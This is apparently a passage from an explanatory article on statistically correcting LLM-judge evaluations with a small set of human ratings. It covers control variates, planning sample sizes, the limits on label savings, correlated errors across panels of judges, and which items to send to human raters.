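estimate = (people's average on the n items) + λ × (LLM's average on all N items − LLM's average on the n items)

Suppose a judge picks chatbot A over chatbot B on 60% of 2,000 pairs. On 100 random pairs that people also rate, the judge picks A 64% of the time and people pick A 58% of the time. The sample seems to contain slightly more good answers from A than usual, so 58% is probably too high. With λ = 0.7, the corrected estimate is 58 + 0.7 × (60 − 64) = 55.2%. If the judge favours A by the same amount everywhere, the bias cancels out because it raises the 60% and the 64% equally.

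The best λ is the covariance of the human and LLM ratings divided by the variance of the LLM ratings. Testers can estimate both from the n items. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

where σ² is the variance of the human ratings and ρ is their correlation with the LLM's. When N is much larger than n, this is close to (1 − ρ²) times the variance without the LLM. If ρ = 0.7, that factor is 0.51, so 51 human-rated items do the work of 100. In the chatbot example, the same correlation would reduce the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.6.

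This method is called control variates, and a closely related one is called prediction-powered inference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against adjusting the judge's prompt using the same human ratings used for the correction, because the judge would then fit those items unusually well and the correction would be too small.

Judge scores still need the correction when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges and graded scales, testers who skipped the correction were most likely to find a false difference when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random noise. Unbiased judges didn't cause this problem, but testers can't tell from agreement alone whether a judge is biased. *Limits to Scalable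 Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's average score by ten points in either direction. Without a correction, such a judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 20 points apart.

Testers can also estimate how often the judge mislabels good and bad responses and correct its results for those errors, much as Lam and Stork do for human error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with prediction-powered methods and derives conditions under which the latter have lower variance.

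### Planning the number of human ratings

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of human ratings a study would need without an LLM. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number needed with one:

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N)

In one of Kim's examples, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. If the LLM rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65. The number of human ratings needed never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), which here is 60, however many items the LLM rates.

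A ρ² of 0.7 requires a correlation of 0.84, which is high for subjective ratings. The table shows how many human ratings would be needed instead of 200 at other correlations.

| Correlation ρ | LLM rates 400 items | LLM rates 2,000 items | LLM rates unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 191 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 136 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 42 | 38 |

Rating more items with the LLM helps a lot only when the correlation is high. The plan also depends on a good estimate of ρ². If a tester assumes ρ² is 0.7 and collects 65 ratings, but it is actually 0.5, those ratings will be equivalent to only 126, not 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system under test.

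### The savings on chatbot comparisons

In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) measured ρ² for pairs of chatbots with at least 100 human votes. Using GPT-4 as a judge would have saved 12.2% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena and 11.9% on MT-Bench. Using any of three reward models would have saved between 5.7% and 12.2%. Further training on votes about other chatbots raised one reward model's saving from 8.3% to 24.8% on Chatbot Arena and from 7.5% to 12.6% on MT-Bench. When the researchers resampled the votes, the actual savings closely matched these predictions.

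Disagreement among voters limits the savings, since a judge can't predict which voter will see an item. Suppose voters split 70–30 on every pair, and each chatbot is the favourite on half of the pairs. Even a judge that predicted the exact split on every pair would have a ρ² of only 0.16 with single votes. With 90–10 splits, ρ² would be 0.64. In general, ρ² can't exceed the reliability of a single rating. Collecting several votes per pair raises the correlation but uses more votes, so it doesn't avoid this limit. Judges newer than GPT-4 may come closer to the limit.

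Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which a set of human ratings is as informative as one about 1.5 times as large, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. None of the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues reached 0.4, and only the retrained reward model exceeded 0.2. The lower threshold seems too strict for a large study, because saving 12% of 10,000 human votes is worthwhile if the LLM ratings are nearly free.

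### Why the best saving is often half

The two-stage design can also test a reward model. For each pair, the tester records whether the reward model's choice matches the human label and, as a cheap substitute, whether it matches the choice of a second LLM judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for this kind of test. Let b be the share of items the tested model gets right, and AG the share on which the cheap verdict about the model matches the true one. Then

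if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

When the judge is no better at judging than the tested model is at its task, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a reward model and a second judge are each wrong on 20 of 100 pairs. The number of human ratings the second judge can save depends on how many mistakes the two share, because the second judge can't reveal a mistake it also makes.

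| Shared mistakes | Human labels saved |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 38% |
| 4 of 20 (independent mistakes) | 26% |
| 10 of 20 | 14% |
| 20 of 20 | 0% |

The best case approaches 50% only as both models become nearly perfect. If each human label is a single rating, some shared mistakes are unavoidable, because both models are counted as wrong when a rater has an unusual opinion.

The proof assumes right-or-wrong scores, a random sample of items, and a method that uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts. For judges that output probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. A better judge raises the limit. One that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could reduce the number of human labels needed to a quarter.

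The condition often fails when testers estimate a chatbot's win rate. For example, a chatbot might win 50% of its comparisons while the judge agrees with people 80% of the time, so AG is greater than b. Halving the number of human votes would still be difficult, because a judge with evenly balanced errors would have to agree with individual voters about 85% of the time. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, people agreed with each other only about 81% of the time when ties were excluded.

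Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings on real data, assuming unlimited free LLM ratings. On MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, adding LLM ratings always helped less than doubling the number of human labels would, and often far less on MMLU. The only exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer increased the savings, but the gain exceeded a doubling only for weaker models. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The limit depends on the gap between the judge and the model being tested, and better models have since appeared in both roles.

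### Why nine judges can count as two

Adding more LLM judges seems like a cheap way to imitate a panel of people. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors correlate at c, the average of n judges has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)c]/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent judges. With c = 0.44, nine judges count as two, and no number of judges can count as more than 1/c = 2.3.

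*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured these correlations for nine LLMs from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets with 100 human ratings per item, and the majority of those ratings served as the correct answer. They also judged 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, which supplies its own correct answers.

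| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on MNLI. When all nine actual judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02% for independent judges. The best judge has an advantage, but testers need human labels to find out which judge that is.

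Some correlation between the judges' errors is natural, because some items are hard for everyone. But even on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.7 votes. Ten ratings drawn from the human pool counted as 4.0 to 5.8. Using only one judge from each developer didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that judges make mistakes independently, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI.

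Effective votes are votes from typical LLMs on the panel, so two of them aren't the same as two people. When Tang and Qu repeated their search for wrongly labelled sentence pairs in Quebec French, a panel of three LLMs did about as well as one person, but not as well as three people.

The two-stage design also saves fewer human labels when the reward model and the second judge make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 20% of pairs, and their errors correlate at 0.44 as they do on RewardBench, the second judge saves only about 12% of the human labels.

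Averaging several judges can still help. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.49 between 13 judges on HelpSteer2. If that is the correlation between their scores, averaging 13 such judges, each with a ρ² of 0.12 with human ratings, would give a ρ² of about 0.23. This would nearly double the saving, but adding more judges would hardly increase it further.

### Choosing which items people rate

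Testers can sample items for human rating more heavily where the LLM is less reliable, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and they weight each rating by the inverse of that chance. If human ratings vary equally in every category, the best sampling rate for a category is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between LLM and human ratings in that category.

In Kim's example, two categories have 500 items each, with ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 human ratings, the best plan uses 33 ratings in the category where the LLM is more reliable and 61 in the other, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan puts most of its ratings in the more reliable category. Sampling both categories at the same rate would take about 101 ratings, so the best plan's gain over equal rates is around 7%. The largest such gain in Kim's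 comparisons was 12.9%.

The categories can also be groups of raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that predicts the LLM's error from raters' demographic details and collects more human ratings from groups whose ratings the LLM predicts badly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample grouped by automatic score, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify them. For example, a tester could sort items into bands by the judge's score and draw a random sample from each.

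Choosing items is different when the aim is to estimate the spread of opinion on each one. A tester might send people the items where the LLM predicts the most even split, but people may really be divided on those, and more ratings won't change that. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates disagreement among people from the judge's ignorance of how they would split. The method treats the LLM's prediction as if it were t human ratings:

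estimated share = (t × predicted share + number of raters who chose the option) / (t + number of raters)

It learns t from existing ratings. Suppose t = 5. One item has ten ratings, split 5–5, and the LLM also predicts 50–50. Another has no ratings, and the LLM predicts 80–20. A new rating is more useful on the second item, because the typical error in its estimated share is about 16 percentage points, compared with 12 for the first. This is true even though the first item looks more uncertain because its estimated split is more even.

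Lail tested this on 3,113 items from the data that Nie and colleagues collected, giving the method between zero and ten human ratings per item. Having people rate the 10% of items where the judge's ignorance was highest reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the items with the most uncertain predictions. But choosing the items with the fewest ratings reduced it by 14.3, which was statistically about as good. The fitted value of t was nearly the same for every item, so little except the number of ratings distinguished one item from another. The method might do better on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar topics, but until someone shows this, the simpler rule is to choose the items with the fewest ratings.

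Asking the judge to rate its own confidence worked badly. In another of Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the weighting, but 15 when the description was detailed and the model's predictions were almost exact.

Items chosen because the judge is uncertain about them aren't a random sample, so a tester can't use their plain average to correct the judge's overall score. To get both a reliable average and good estimates for individual items, a tester can reserve part of the rating budget for a random sample and spend the rest on the items with the fewest ratings.
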